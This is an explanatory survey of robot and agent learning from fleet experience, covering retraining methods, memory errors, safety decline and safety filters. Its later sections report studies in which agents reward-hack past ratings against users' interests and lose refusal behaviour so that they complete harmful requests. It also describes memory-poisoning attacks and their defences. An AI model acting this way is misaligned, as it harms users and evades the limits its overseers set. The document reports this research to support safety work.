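Suppose the robot grips the portafilter straight in 30% of attempts and at an angle in 70%, and that 80% of the straight grasps and 20% of the angled ones get a positive label. Then 24% of all attempts are straight grasps with a positive label, and 14% are angled grasps with one. With the positive label in its input, the policy should therefore grip straight about 63% of the time. Repeating the process with new attempts can raise this further. But a movement that never occurs in the data has a probability of zero with or without the label, so RECAP depends on random variation and human corrections to find new movements.

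The method labels every human correction as positive, which assumes that experts always correct well. But Physical Intelligence's own researchers note that taking over from a moving robot is disruptive and that even experts can't guarantee consistent corrections.

### What RECAP achieved

The main results in *π*0.6* compare the final policy with the same model after training on demonstrations only. Adding data from the robots more than doubled successful completions per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final policy succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except varied laundry, which the team scored on one of the hardest items, a button-up shirt. The company also ran the espresso robot for 13 hours, which shows endurance but not how often it succeeded.

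These gains came from both practice and human coaching. For espresso, the team collected 414 autonomous attempts and 429 with corrections. A separate test on T-shirts and shorts used only autonomous attempts, 300 in each of two rounds, and completions per hour rose by about 50%. Robots can therefore improve without corrections, at least on a task they already do fairly well.

Another test targeted a single mistake, folding a T-shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. The paper's main text attributes this to reinforcement learning alone, but its appendix lists several hundred correction episodes collected for the same experiment. It is unclear whether the training used them.

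Retraining can produce a policy that is slower than the one it replaces, even when the developers have plenty of data and the success rate is rising. In box assembly, the team collected 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections in each round. Completions per hour fell after the first round, then rose to about twice the original rate after the second.

People remain part of the loop. They judge the outcomes, reset the scene between attempts and provide corrections.

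### FERT: using failures to choose which successes to copy

Corrections become a bottleneck as a fleet grows, because someone has to watch each robot and be ready to take over. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes FERT, a method that needs no corrections after the initial training. The team used it with as many as 96 robots. People still reset the scene and label each attempt as a success or a failure.

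FERT never trains the policy to copy a failed attempt. It uses the failure to search for successful attempts that passed through a similar situation:

1. The system takes up to three seconds of the failed attempt, ending a third of a second before the recording stops.
2. It compares this clip with the successful attempts in a shared collection, using image features and joint positions. The comparison keeps events in order but allows the successful robot to have moved up to twice as slowly.
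3. It selects the ten closest matches, at most one from each successful attempt, and extends each by one second in both directions.
4. It raises the priority of the movements in those matches, so that training uses them more often.
5. It trains the policy to imitate successful movements, chosen in proportion to their priority.

For example, if a robot fails while pushing a charger into its slot, the policy trains more on recordings of other robots doing this correctly. This resembles retrieval from an experience store, but the retrieved movements are used to train the policy rather than to inform the robot's next decision.

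Each time the system finds matches for a new failure, it updates the priority w of a movement:

new w = 0.88 × old w + (share of the movement that lies inside a match)

A movement that no longer appears in any match loses half its priority after five or six updates, so training concentrates on the fleet's recent mistakes.

The team began with π0 and trained it separately for each task, first on demonstrations and then on human corrections. They applied FERT to the resulting policies and tested them on two robots that had contributed no training data, with 120 trials per task:

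| Task | Robots used for FERT | Success before FERT | Success after FERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Setting up a phone charger | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packing a phone box | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

The gain in flower arranging amounts to a single trial, but the gains in phone charging and packing are far too large to be due to chance. The policies also beat people who steered the same robots remotely, by an average of 16.7 percentage points. That comparison is weak evidence of how well people would do these tasks with their own hands.

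### How much of the gain comes from FERT

The team compared FERT with RECAP, which averaged 11.5 points lower across the five tasks. On phone packing, RECAP's success rate was 75.0%, slightly below that of the policy it started from. However, the team ran their own version of RECAP for only one round, whereas Physical Intelligence needed two rounds to speed up box assembly. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which method would perform better with equal effort.

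A test that removed parts of FERT is more informative. With 16 robots packing phones, the full method reached a success rate of 86.7%. When the team turned off the failure search and trained on all successes equally, the rate was 64.2%, below the starting policy's 79.2%. Copying only successful attempts can therefore make a robot worse. One plausible reason is that most of a successful recording shows steps the robot already does well, so equal sampling gives little practice on the difficult ones. A successful attempt can also contain clumsy movements that happened to work.

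FERT was also sensitive to its settings. Success fell to 57.5% without the extra second on each side of a match, and to 75.0% when the robots received new weights every 100 training steps instead of every 500.

With a small fleet of eight robots, FERT made the policies for stool assembly and phone packing worse. The team suggests that a small fleet may not collect enough varied successes to match its failures. Each robot collected data for the same amount of time regardless of fleet size, so larger fleets also had more data. The experiment therefore can't show whether 96 robots would beat 16 robots working six times as long.

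The 96-robot run lasted nearly eight hours, including a lunch break. On average, one of the robots developed a fault every 22 minutes, but the fleet lost only 1.3% of total robot time to faults because the others kept working. Each robot finished an attempt about every four minutes, so people had to label and reset roughly 24 attempts a minute across the fleet.

### Updating the weights while the fleet works

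RECAP collects a batch of attempts, retrains the policy and then sends it back to the robots. *SOP* (2026), from the robot maker AgiBot, describes a system that trains continuously. Robots upload each attempt when it ends, and a central computer keeps adjusting the policy's weights. New weights usually reach the robots within seconds or tens of seconds. Each robot installs them only between attempts, so its policy doesn't change during a task.

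SOP can use different training methods. It worked best when a person took over from a robot that was about to fail and the policy learned from the correction. Ten robots shared one policy and worked for three hours on restocking groceries, folding laundry and assembling boxes. The final success rates were 94%, 96% and 98%.

Another test compared fresh experience with more demonstrations. Adding 80 hours of demonstrations raised a weaker model's success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of SOP raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. The difference makes sense because demonstrators can't predict which mistakes a policy will make, whereas corrections during use address those mistakes directly.

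More robots also sped up learning. One robot needed 174 minutes to reach 80% success at restocking, two needed 127 and four needed 72. The team describes this scaling as nearly linear, although four robots learned only 2.4 times as fast as one.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built on SOP in *Learning while Deploying*, replacing its training method with a new form of reinforcement learning. They ran the new method on 16 two-armed robots and eight tasks, including restocking shelves and three-to-five-minute jobs such as making tea and mixing cocktails. One shared policy averaged a 95% success rate, typically after a few hours of real-world practice.

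Their method differs from RECAP in two ways. Its value model predicts a range of possible outcomes and does not average them, because an average can hide a movement that works well but appears in only a few recordings. The system also calculates which small changes to a movement would raise its estimated value, then trains the policy toward those changes while keeping it close to a reference policy. RECAP only labels movements that a robot or person has already made.

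This uses the data more fully but relies more on the value model. If that model overrates a risky movement, training can push the policy towards it. A few lucky successes could also look like evidence of a good technique.

### Rebuilding failures and patching a frozen policy

*F4R* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds failures in simulation, because practising on real robots can break things and a rare failure may not recur for weeks. A vision-language model analyses the recording to identify the first step that went wrong and the conditions that seem to matter, such as an object's position. The robot photographs the objects with its wrist camera, and software turns the images into a simulated scene.

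The system then creates scenes that vary the conditions connected with the failure and keep the rest fixed. It adapts movements from earlier successes to these scenes and trains the policy on the adapted movements together with the original real-world demonstrations. Finally, it trains the policy with reinforcement learning in simulation.

On four real tasks, the resulting policy succeeded 93.75% of the time in familiar conditions and 90.0% in unfamiliar ones. A policy trained on a matched budget of extra human demonstrations of the failed cases reached 71.25% in the unfamiliar conditions. F4R's weak point is the diagnosis. If the vision-language model attributes a failure to an object's position when the cause was a slippery surface, the policy will train on thousands of versions of the wrong problem. The simulation also has to reproduce friction and contact well enough for the new movements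 to work on a real robot.

*FailPatch* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team, keeps the VLA's original weights frozen and trains a small additional network, placed just before the part of the VLA that outputs movements. The network contains eight correctors and a selector. At each chunk, the selector either applies one corrector to the VLA's internal signals or leaves them unchanged.

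Failed attempts don't show what the robot should have done, so FailPatch uses successful demonstrations to train its correctors to produce useful movements. It uses the robot's own attempts to train the selector, which learns when to intervene. GPT-5.5 marks where each failed attempt started to go wrong, and training treats everything before that point as behaviour to preserve. In simulation, these marks fell within one action chunk of a person's marks in 80% of failures.

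The team tested FailPatch on four simulated tasks, using 50 successful and 50 failed attempts per task. The average success rate rose from 49.5% to 60.5%, or 44 more successes in 400 trials. The same network trained only on demonstrations scored 49.25%, so the gain depended on the robot's own attempts. The team also reports an improvement of 16.7 percentage points on three real tasks.

One of the comparisons is relevant to RECAP and π0.7. When the team fine-tuned the whole policy with a text label for success or failure, its success rate fell to 40.75%. With each chunk labelled separately, the rate was 46.0%, still below that of the original policy. Adding outcome labels to a small amount of data is apparently not enough to improve a policy. Physical Intelligence had far more data, labelled movements by estimated progress, and used such labels from pre-training onwards, any of which could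 explain its better results.

### What changes when the lesson is in the weights

A note about a sticking drawer normally affects a robot only when the robot retrieves it, whereas new weights affect every robot that installs them, in every situation. A robot can therefore benefit from a mistake it never made, which is the main attraction of fleet learning. But a person who wrongly labels a spill as a success can also slightly change the behaviour of the whole fleet.

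People also can't directly read what a robot has learned from retraining. PhysMem's false rule about unrotated parts was a sentence that a person could find and dispute. After retraining, the same rule would be spread across millions or billions of numerical weights, mixed with everything else the model has learned. Developers can compare the old and new weights, but they have to test the robot to find out which situations it will now handle differently.

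Deleting a recording doesn't undo what the robot learned from it either. FERT routinely drops older recordings because its collection keeps only recent successes, but the weights those recordings helped to shape carry over into the next update.

Bad lessons are harder to remove from some systems than others, depending partly on where each round of training starts. RECAP starts from the same pre-trained weights every time and retrains on all the data collected for the task. If developers discover a bad recording, they can leave it out of the next round so that it doesn't directly affect the new policy, though it may still have an indirect effect through data that robots collected later using the affected policy. SOP keeps adjusting its latest weights, so removing a recording prevents further training on it but doesn't undo its past effect. FailPatch is the easiest to reverse because removing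 the added network restores the original policy, including its faults.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Retraining a network on new data can also make it lose much of what it learned before, including abilities unrelated to that data. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same weights are used for many tasks, and training changes them to reduce the error on the current data only.

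A model with a single weight w shows how learning a new task can undo an old one. Suppose its error on the old task is (w − 1)² and its error on the new task is (w − 3)². After training on the old task, w is 1 and the old error is zero. Training only on the new task then moves w to 3, which raises the old error to 4. Training on both equally gives w = 2, with an error of 1 on each. A large network has many more weights and can often do both tasks well, but only if its training continues to take the old task into account in some way.

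These systems protect old abilities in different ways. SOP gives each task equal weight and draws 20% to 80% of each task's training examples from new experience and the rest from earlier demonstrations. F4R includes the original demonstrations in both stages of training. RECAP returns to the pre-trained weights, which prevents small losses from building up over many rounds, a problem its developers call drift. FailPatch does not change the old weights, but its selector could still apply a correction where none is needed.

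There is little direct evidence of how well these measures work. To measure forgetting, developers would test a VLA on tasks left out of the retraining, both before and after it. SOP's high success rates don't measure forgetting because the tests covered the same three kinds of task as the training. *SOP* lists learning new skills without catastrophic forgetting as an open problem.

Some related results show that the concern is reasonable. The FERT team also trained policies on human corrections from a single robot, and some of these policies did worse than before on three difficult tasks. The team suspects that the policies had adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. They got worse at the task being trained, which is easier to notice than getting worse at other tasks. MemER's trouble with pauses and retries after fine-tuning is closer to forgetting.

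A household robot may do hundreds of jobs, and if a fleet updates every few minutes, developers have no time to retest every job on real hardware. They could run a fixed set of old tasks in simulation before each update, but these tests would miss the loss of any ability they didn't cover.

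## How stored experience becomes wrong or unsafe

Retraining can make a robot lose some of its abilities, but its memory can also cause mistakes while the weights stay frozen. A description of an object may be wrong from the start, or the software may store a failure as a success. The robot can also draw the wrong lesson from a real success. Once stored, an error can affect later attempts, which the software then stores too. Outsiders can also plant false records.

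### False records of the surroundings

A robot that moves through a building or a street can keep a map of the objects it has passed, with a written description of each. A vision-language model usually writes these descriptions, and the map software treats them as correct. If the camera saw an object from far away or in poor light, the model may write a confident but wrong description. In an example from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported by Infobae, a system recorded a grey chimney as a squirrel. MIT's researchers also imagine a robot that can't find a defibrillator in an emergency because it has recorded the device as a fire extinguisher.

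Zhang, Gorlo and Carlone (2026), in *Remember with Confidence*, present UQ-DAAAM, a system that looks for doubtful descriptions and tries to correct them. The preprint dates from June 2026, and MIT announced the work in November. The system works as follows:

1. It selects about three images of each object, preferring those in which the object is large and central. A vision-language model describes the object in each image.
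2. It calculates an uncertainty score, which is high when the descriptions disagree or when the model gave low probabilities to its own words.
3. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system obtains descriptions from up to two more images.
4. A language model merges the descriptions, favouring the later ones where they conflict. It may use only details that appear in at least one description, and it can keep alternatives such as "white or gray".

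The score is u = log det(ZᵀZ + λI), where I is the identity matrix and λ is a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable. Each column of Z is a vector that represents one description, scaled to length 1 and multiplied by a weight γ = exp(α(1 − p)). Here p is the average probability the model gave to the description's words, and α sets how much a low p increases the weight. For two descriptions with cosine similarity s and weights of 1, the determinant is about 1 − s². It is 0.19 for a similarity of 0.9 and 0.91 for a similarity of 0.3, so disagreement raises the score. If p falls from 1 to 0.5 for both descriptions and α is 1, the determinant becomes about 7.4 times as large.

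Zhang and colleagues tested the system on recordings of outdoor routes up to 1.64 kilometres long. It selected 6,324 of 18,298 objects for another look. The score fell below the threshold for 92.3% of the objects flagged as uncertain, compared with 34.2% when the system used the same budget on objects with poor images and 5.6% when it chose objects at random. The share of descriptive questions answered correctly from the map rose from 71.1% to 76.1%, compared with 74.3% for the best of four other uncertainty measures. The average error in locating objects fell from 41.75 to 37.84 metres, but rose from 53.47 to 58.94 metres in the long-recording group.

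The 92% figure covers only the objects the system flagged, as OKDIARIO's *Confundía una chimenea con una ardilla* correctly states, and not all objects around the robot, as Infobae reports. A lower score doesn't mean that the description is right. In one case, the system got a clearer picture of a bicycle rack and the rack's score fell, but the final description was of a phone booth. If every image leads to the same mistake, the descriptions agree and the system may never flag the object.

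According to the paper's appendix, the extra descriptions came while the system was shutting down after a run. The tests therefore show that the system can repair a map afterwards, but not that a robot would correct a record before acting on it.

An accurate record of an object's location becomes false when someone moves the object. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026) examined 400 failed episodes by an agent built on GPT-5.4-mini, 100 from each of four types of task. In three of the four types, the most common errors were failures to use the memory properly, such as going to an outdated location or ignoring an earlier correction. Keeping more history would not have helped, because the agent already had its full history and needed to replace old information with new.

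Long-term memory can be useful even when some of it is unreliable. In *NavHarness* (2026), a robot had to find objects in a house over a series of tours. Carrying experience over from earlier tours raised the main success measure from 72.8% to 80.5%. When given a dark photograph of a refrigerator, the robot recognized the appliance if it had this memory, but otherwise searched the basement for a second one. Failed searches were also useful, because the robot had noted other objects along the way and could correct those notes later. *NavHarness* still lists the reliability of memory as a limitation.

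### Failures stored as successes

A robot that stores its past successes will also store some failures if its success detector mistakes them for successes. Suppose a robot succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts, and the detector correctly labels 90% of the successes and 90% of the failures. The robot then stores 27 of the 30 successes, but also 7 of the 70 failures. Of the 34 attempts stored as successes, about 21% are failures.

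More generally, suppose the robot succeeds in a fraction s of attempts, and the detector recognizes a fraction a of the successes and b of the failures. Then:

false share = (1 − s)(1 − b) / [sa + (1 − s)(1 − b)]

The share of stored entries that are false depends heavily on how often the robot succeeds. If it succeeds in only 10 of 100 attempts, the same detector accepts nine successes and nine failures, so half the entries are false. This is a problem because a robot has the most to gain from memory on the tasks it usually fails.

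Real detectors vary widely in accuracy. *Guardian* (2025) describes a vision-language model that recognized 91% of successful executions and 76% of failed ones in its tests. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 95.2%, the average of the accuracy on successes and on failures. The test used 268 attempts by the same model of robot arm as in the training data.

The detector scored a success higher than a failure about 89% of the time on attempts from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, compared with more than 99% on the familiar arm. The original model, without the extra training, did slightly better on the unfamiliar attempts, at 90%. Chen, an independent researcher working alone, ran these tests himself.

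*FailBench* (2026) compared failure detectors on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of which used real robots. The detectors were reliable when they could tell from an object's movement whether the attempt had worked. They did little better than chance when success depended on physical contact, such as whether a part had clicked into place. On assembly tasks of this kind, no model had a balanced accuracy above 60%. All five specialist detectors that could be compared directly with the general models they were trained from did worse than those models.

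The following table applies the formula to these results, assuming for *RoboJev* and *FailBench* that the detector is equally accurate on successes and failures.

| Detector | False share if the robot succeeds 10% of the time | 30% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev, familiar robot (95.2%) | 31% | 11% | 1% |
| Example above (90%) | 50% | 21% | 3% |
| Guardian (91% of successes, 76% of failures) | 70% | 38% | 6% |
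| Best possible in FailBench's assembly tasks (60%) | 86% | 61% | 14% |

Many attempts flagged as successes can actually be failures. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examined two simulated tasks in which the objects' position and friction varied. Of the 500 episodes flagged as successes in each task, 238 (47.6%) were failures in the transfer task and 159 (31.8%) were failures in the insertion task. These rates come from one simulated set-up, but a robot that learned from these flags would treat hundreds of failures as examples to follow.

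False successes do the most harm when a robot imitates what it retrieves, as it does in Retrieve-then-Steer. They matter less when a system uses its records only to warn the robot.

### Wrong causes and unsafe shortcuts

A correctly labelled success can still teach the wrong lesson. Suppose a robot's gripper slips on a wet jar lid. It squeezes harder, the lid turns, and the software stores the lesson "grip harder after a slip". The gripper slipped because the lid was wet, and drying the lid might have worked just as well, but the lesson doesn't mention water. If the robot later applies the lesson to a slipping wine glass, it may break the glass.

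The problem can grow when a robot retries with more force. Suppose it starts at 10 newtons and increases the force by 25% after each failure. After five failures, it is using about 31 newtons. If that attempt works and the software saves 31 newtons as the new starting point, the force can rise further on the next difficult lid. Nothing in this process lowers it, because a success at 31 newtons doesn't show whether 15 would have been enough.

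A robot without memory can't escalate in this way, but it can repeat a harmful movement indefinitely. In one *ActiveArena* task, π0.5 kept handling a block it had already placed, while MemER, which keeps selected images, moved on to the next one. A robot can also use memory to decide when to stop. If it has a record of three failed attempts, each with more force, it has good reason to ask for help, provided the developers have given it that option.

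How developers score attempts affects which lessons are kept. Suppose a gentle method opens 80 of 100 jars and breaks none, while a forceful method opens 90 and breaks two. A score that counts only completed tasks favours the forceful method. The gentle method would score higher only if each broken jar cancelled out more than five completed tasks. Scores based on time similarly favour speed. RECAP's value function, for example, counts steps, so force affects it only indirectly, as when a person labels an attempt a failure because something broke.

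The jar example is hypothetical, but researchers have measured how often robots succeed at a task unsafely. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) notes that the success tests for robot policies often set no limit on contact force, how far the robot pushes other objects, or how far it tilts what it is holding. In a small trial on a real robot arm, 4 of 26 successful attempts were unsafe. Training with safety labels made a policy with near-perfect success rates safer. The training compared pairs of attempts that had both succeeded, so success labels could not have produced this improvement.

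The gap was much larger in *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark that checks for hazards before, during and after a task. Across the policies tested, about 71% of successful attempts were unsafe. Two policies, π0.5 and Cosmos3, completed far more tasks than GR00T but also left unsafe or unstable results more often. Because the benchmark is designed to test safety, the 71% figure is not an estimate for ordinary housework.

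Cameras alone may not reveal forceful collisions. *ContactBench 1.0* (2026) found that policies relying only on vision struggled to avoid them. For instance, while a robot was threading a nut onto a screw, its gripper's fingers could hit the base and cause a spike in force. A success detector that checks only the finished assembly would miss the collision.

The policies tested in these three benchmarks were not learning from stored experience. The results show that unsafe successes occur and could be stored, but not how often a robot would copy them.

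The closest measurement of such copying comes from software agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave an agent a history of past actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. In one example, a service agent whose refunds had earned good ratings offered a refund that the customer hadn't asked for. In more than 60% of cases, leading models chose actions that had earned good ratings before but went against the interests of the user or the business. The researchers wrote the histories by hand to test for this weakness, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower.

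A memory system can reduce this risk by testing whether a lesson still applies, as PhysMem does with its rules. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) argues that most earlier systems select a relevant experience and pass it on without checking whether its actions and assumptions fit the present task. The paper's method keeps the parts of a remembered plan that still apply and repairs the actions that don't.

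These benchmarks are experiments, so they cannot show whether a learned memory has ever caused a real injury or property damage. Tracing an accident to a memory would require accident records and a log of what the robot retrieved just before it moved.

### Errors that feed on themselves

When a robot or a software agent retrieves an old attempt, it tends to act in a similar way. If that attempt was a mistake and the software stores the new result, a later search may return both the original mistake and its copy.

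A simple model shows how this can build up. Suppose an agent makes a mistake 10% of the time after retrieving a correct record and 80% of the time after retrieving a wrong one. If a fraction x of its records are wrong, its error rate is:

f = 0.1(1 − x) + 0.8x = 0.1 + 0.7x

In a simple model, an agent picks one recent record at random to guide each attempt, and it makes mistakes 10% of the time when every record in the store is correct. If the software stores every attempt, mistakes enter the store and lead to more mistakes, until a third of the records and a third of the attempts are wrong. If a detector that is right 60% of the time checks each attempt before storage, the error rate settles at 20%. With a detector that is right 90% of the time, it settles at about 11%. Real systems are more complicated, but the model shows why checks before storage can matter so much.

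Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found the same pattern in three software agents. One answered questions about health records, one planned a car's path using recorded driving data, and one identified attacks on a network. Each started with a small store, and the researchers compared four ways of managing it:

| What the software stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
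|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts approved by a language model | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

All three agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new, although the difference was negligible for network attacks. For driving, a language model's approval wasn't enough to make new memories worthwhile, but the strict check, which stands in for a careful human reviewer, made them clearly useful.

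Xiong and colleagues measured the damage from wrong records by rerunning the driving planner with the same retrieved situations but with each stored path replaced by the correct one. The planner did better immediately. With weaker checks or none, its lead over the version using the stored paths grew during the run, which suggests that errors were building up.

Deleting records that had repeatedly led to poor results helped only with a good judge. It raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7% with the strict check, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% with a language model as the judge, probably because the model discarded useful records.

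Deleting a wrong lesson may also leave its effects in place. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a loop in which an agent follows a faulty rule, the software records what the agent did, and a language model derives the same rule from that record. If someone deletes the rule but keeps the record, the model can derive the rule again.

Anti-Persistence, an alternative to storing lessons, keeps only records of past attempts and their outcomes. For each new task, the agent either reads relevant records directly or uses guidance that a language model writes from them and the software deletes afterwards. In simulated household tasks described in text, an agent based on Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded its guidance and 26.7% when it stored the guidance for later use. With a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, the difference was much smaller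 (96.0% and 92.7%).

Vetting lessons before storing them had mixed results. In a separate test on simulated online shopping, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 vet each lesson. For an agent that relied on stored lessons, this raised the success rate from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when they added the vetted lessons to Anti-Persistence, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%.

The evidence that faulty lessons cause new faulty lessons is weaker. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson as suspect if agents did worse on tasks where they had retrieved it. In most settings, lessons derived from attempts that had used a suspect lesson were more likely to be suspect. Difficult tasks could also produce this pattern, because an agent might retrieve certain lessons mainly when a task is hard. The team claims only an association between using suspect lessons and producing new ones.

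The same results also support using memory. Across nine combinations of model and task, agents with stored lessons succeeded 49.0% of the time on average, compared with about 41% for ReAct, a standard agent design that keeps nothing from earlier tasks. Flawed lessons were usually better than none, though temporary guidance did better still, at 59.9%.

### Safety behaviour that declines with experience

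Experience can make an agent less safe even when every record is accurate and harmless. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let software agents gather experience from ordinary tasks and then gave them harmful instructions. They tested seven models on web tasks and simulated household tasks, without changing the models' weights. Every model carried out more harmful instructions with the experience than without it on all three benchmarks. On household tasks, GPT-4o's rate rose from 21.2% to 29.0% and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 24.5% to 36.4%.

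The researchers attribute this mainly to what the records contain. A record of a completed task shows how to do something, such as opening a container and placing an object inside, but not when to refuse. An agent that retrieves several such records gets several examples of carrying out a task, and retrieving more of them made the agents less safe.

A longer input might have had the same effect regardless of its content, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the retrieved experience with extra instructions of equal length. In this second experiment, GPT-4o carried out 21.2% of harmful household instructions with neither addition, 23.4% with the extra instructions, and 27.9% with the experience. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from the experience itself.

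Some of the decline in safety reflects greater competence. In about a quarter of the household cases where GPT-4o switched from safe to unsafe behaviour, the experience mainly helped it produce correctly formatted output. The agent had been safe before partly because it failed to carry out the instruction. This is still a safety problem, since a robot that becomes more capable through experience can also get better at harmful tasks.

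Storing examples of refusal reduced the harm, but the agents then also refused more ordinary tasks. Safety usually worsened early and stayed worse, and it continued to decline in runs of more than 800 steps.

Shao and colleagues found a larger drop in a coding agent. After it summarized strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming work, its refusal rate for requests to write harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of such requests it completed successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The researchers also found that models became less safe after training on self-generated data, so the risk isn't limited to frozen models.

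Neither study used a physical robot. The results are most relevant to robots in which a language model reads past experience and decides what to do, as in PhysMem. A VLA that simply turns an instruction into movements may have little tendency to refuse even before it gains experience, so there may be less of that tendency to weaken. Developers would need to test robots directly by giving them the same harmful instructions before and after months of ordinary work.

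### Tampering and its defences

Someone who plants false records in an agent's memory can alter its behaviour in later tasks. Most defences come from work on software agents. *The Price of Safety* (2026) groups them by whether they act when the agent writes a record, when it retrieves one, or just before the record affects a decision.

The first defence is to record where each memory came from. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes stores that attach a source, version, time and sensitivity level to every entry. If a source later proves unreliable, an operator can find its entries and restore an earlier version of the store. In another system in the survey, a person reviews new memories before the agent can use them. This is safer but slow for a fleet that produces thousands of records a day.

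Write permissions limit who can add records. In *MemLineage* (2026), each party with permission to write signs its entries with a secret cryptographic key, so the software can check who wrote them. This helps against outsiders, but a signature doesn't show that a record is true. If a robot's own success detector mistakes a failure for a success, the false record will still have a valid signature.

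Checking memories before they are used addresses part of this gap. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a system that keeps a memory's source and trust level attached even after a language model has summarized it. Before the agent acts, the system checks whether the memories behind the action are trustworthy enough for the risk involved.

A robot could apply the same principle to its movements. It might use a note from an unknown source to choose which cupboard to search first, but not to increase its gripper's force. This check would still depend on someone ranking the risks correctly, and it could miss errors in trusted records. The robot would therefore also need a safety filter that limits its movements whatever its memory contains.

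## Physical limits that do not depend on memory

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors. It compares each command with fixed limits on speed, force, distance from people and objects, and where the arm may move. If a command would break a limit, the filter changes or blocks it. The check uses only the command and current sensor readings, so it works the same way whether the command comes from the original weights, retrained weights or a retrieved memory.

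If a filter caps grip force at 20 newtons, the robot that learned to start opening jars with 31 newtons keeps that bad lesson in its memory, but its gripper never applies more than 20. This works only if the robot's learning software can't edit the cap, so engineers have to keep such limits where the learning software has no write access.

A fixed cap is enough to limit speed or grip force. A distance limit is harder to enforce, because an arm moving fast just outside the limit can't stop before crossing it.

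### The control barrier function

Engineers often handle this with a control barrier function. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define it as a quantity h, calculated from the robot's state, that is positive while the robot is safely inside a limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. In its simplest form, the rule is that h may fall no faster than a fixed multiple α of itself:

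dh/dt ≥ −αh

Far from the limit, h is large and is allowed to fall quickly. Near the limit it can fall only slowly, and at the limit it cannot fall at all. A rule that never let h fall would also be safe, but the robot could then never move closer to a person than it already was.

When the policy's command u₀ breaks the rule, the filter searches for the command u that obeys the rule and is closest to u₀, minimizing ‖u − u₀‖². A command that already obeys the rule passes through unchanged.

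Suppose an arm must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person. With d for the distance in metres, we can set h = d − 0.5. If the arm approaches at speed v, the distance shrinks at that speed, so dh/dt = −v. With a multiple of 1 per second, the rule becomes:

v ≤ d − 0.5

At 1.1 metres, the arm may approach at no more than 0.6 metres per second. If the robot has learned to reach quickly and the policy outputs 1.0 metres per second, the filter cuts this to 0.6 and leaves any sideways movement unchanged. If the arm keeps approaching at the highest permitted speed, it is 0.72 metres away after one second and 0.53 metres away after three, and it never reaches 0.5 metres.

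A larger multiple lets the arm start slowing down closer to the person. Two of the filters described below use a multiple of 10. With that multiple, the same request for 1.0 metres per second would pass unchanged until the arm was 0.6 metres from the person, and the arm would then have to stop within 10 centimetres.

The calculation assumes accurate sensing, a person who stands still and an arm that slows down instantly. If the sensor overestimates the distance by 20 centimetres, the arm can come within 30 centimetres of the person. If the person walks towards the arm at 0.5 metres per second, the permitted speed at a distance of 1.1 metres should be only 0.1 metres per second, but a filter that ignores the person's movement allows 0.6 metres per second. If the arm takes 0.2 seconds to respond, it travels 20 centimetres at 1.0 metres per second before it begins to slow.

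The rule can correct some of these errors afterwards, although the correction comes too late if the arm has already hit someone. At a distance of 0.4 metres, h is −0.1, so the arm has to back away at 0.1 metres per second or more. Ames and colleagues point out that, in general, the rule drives a system back towards the safe region after noise or a modelling error has pushed it out.

### Backup controllers, emergency stops and human override

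Some safety filters replace the policy's command instead of adjusting it. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) lists two such approaches, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability and model-predictive shielding, alongside barrier functions.

Model-predictive shielding uses a backup controller, which may be a simple program that only brakes and holds the arm still. Before the robot carries out each command from its policy, the software predicts where the command would take it and checks whether the backup could still stop it safely from there. If so, the command goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup takes over. An arm moving at 1.0 metres per second that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 centimetres to stop, so the backup has to take over while at least that much space remains. Reachability methods instead compute in advance the states from which the robot can no longer avoid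 a collision, and take control before it enters one.

A braking program doesn't change when the robot learns, and engineers can analyse it far more thoroughly than a network with billions of weights. But its guarantee depends on accurate measurements of speed, distance and braking strength.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a filter with no backup for cases where no command satisfies every constraint. In those cases, the filter records the event and sends the policy's original command to the arm, so it gives no protection in some of the most tightly constrained situations.

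An emergency stop lets a person cut the motors' power or apply the brakes, ideally through a circuit that bypasses the policy and its memory. Someone must be close and quick enough to use it, and stopping can be dangerous. A humanoid robot without power may fall over, and an arm that freezes may leave a hot pan above someone's lap. A human override lets an operator take control of the robot and put the pan down, but this takes longer and requires training.

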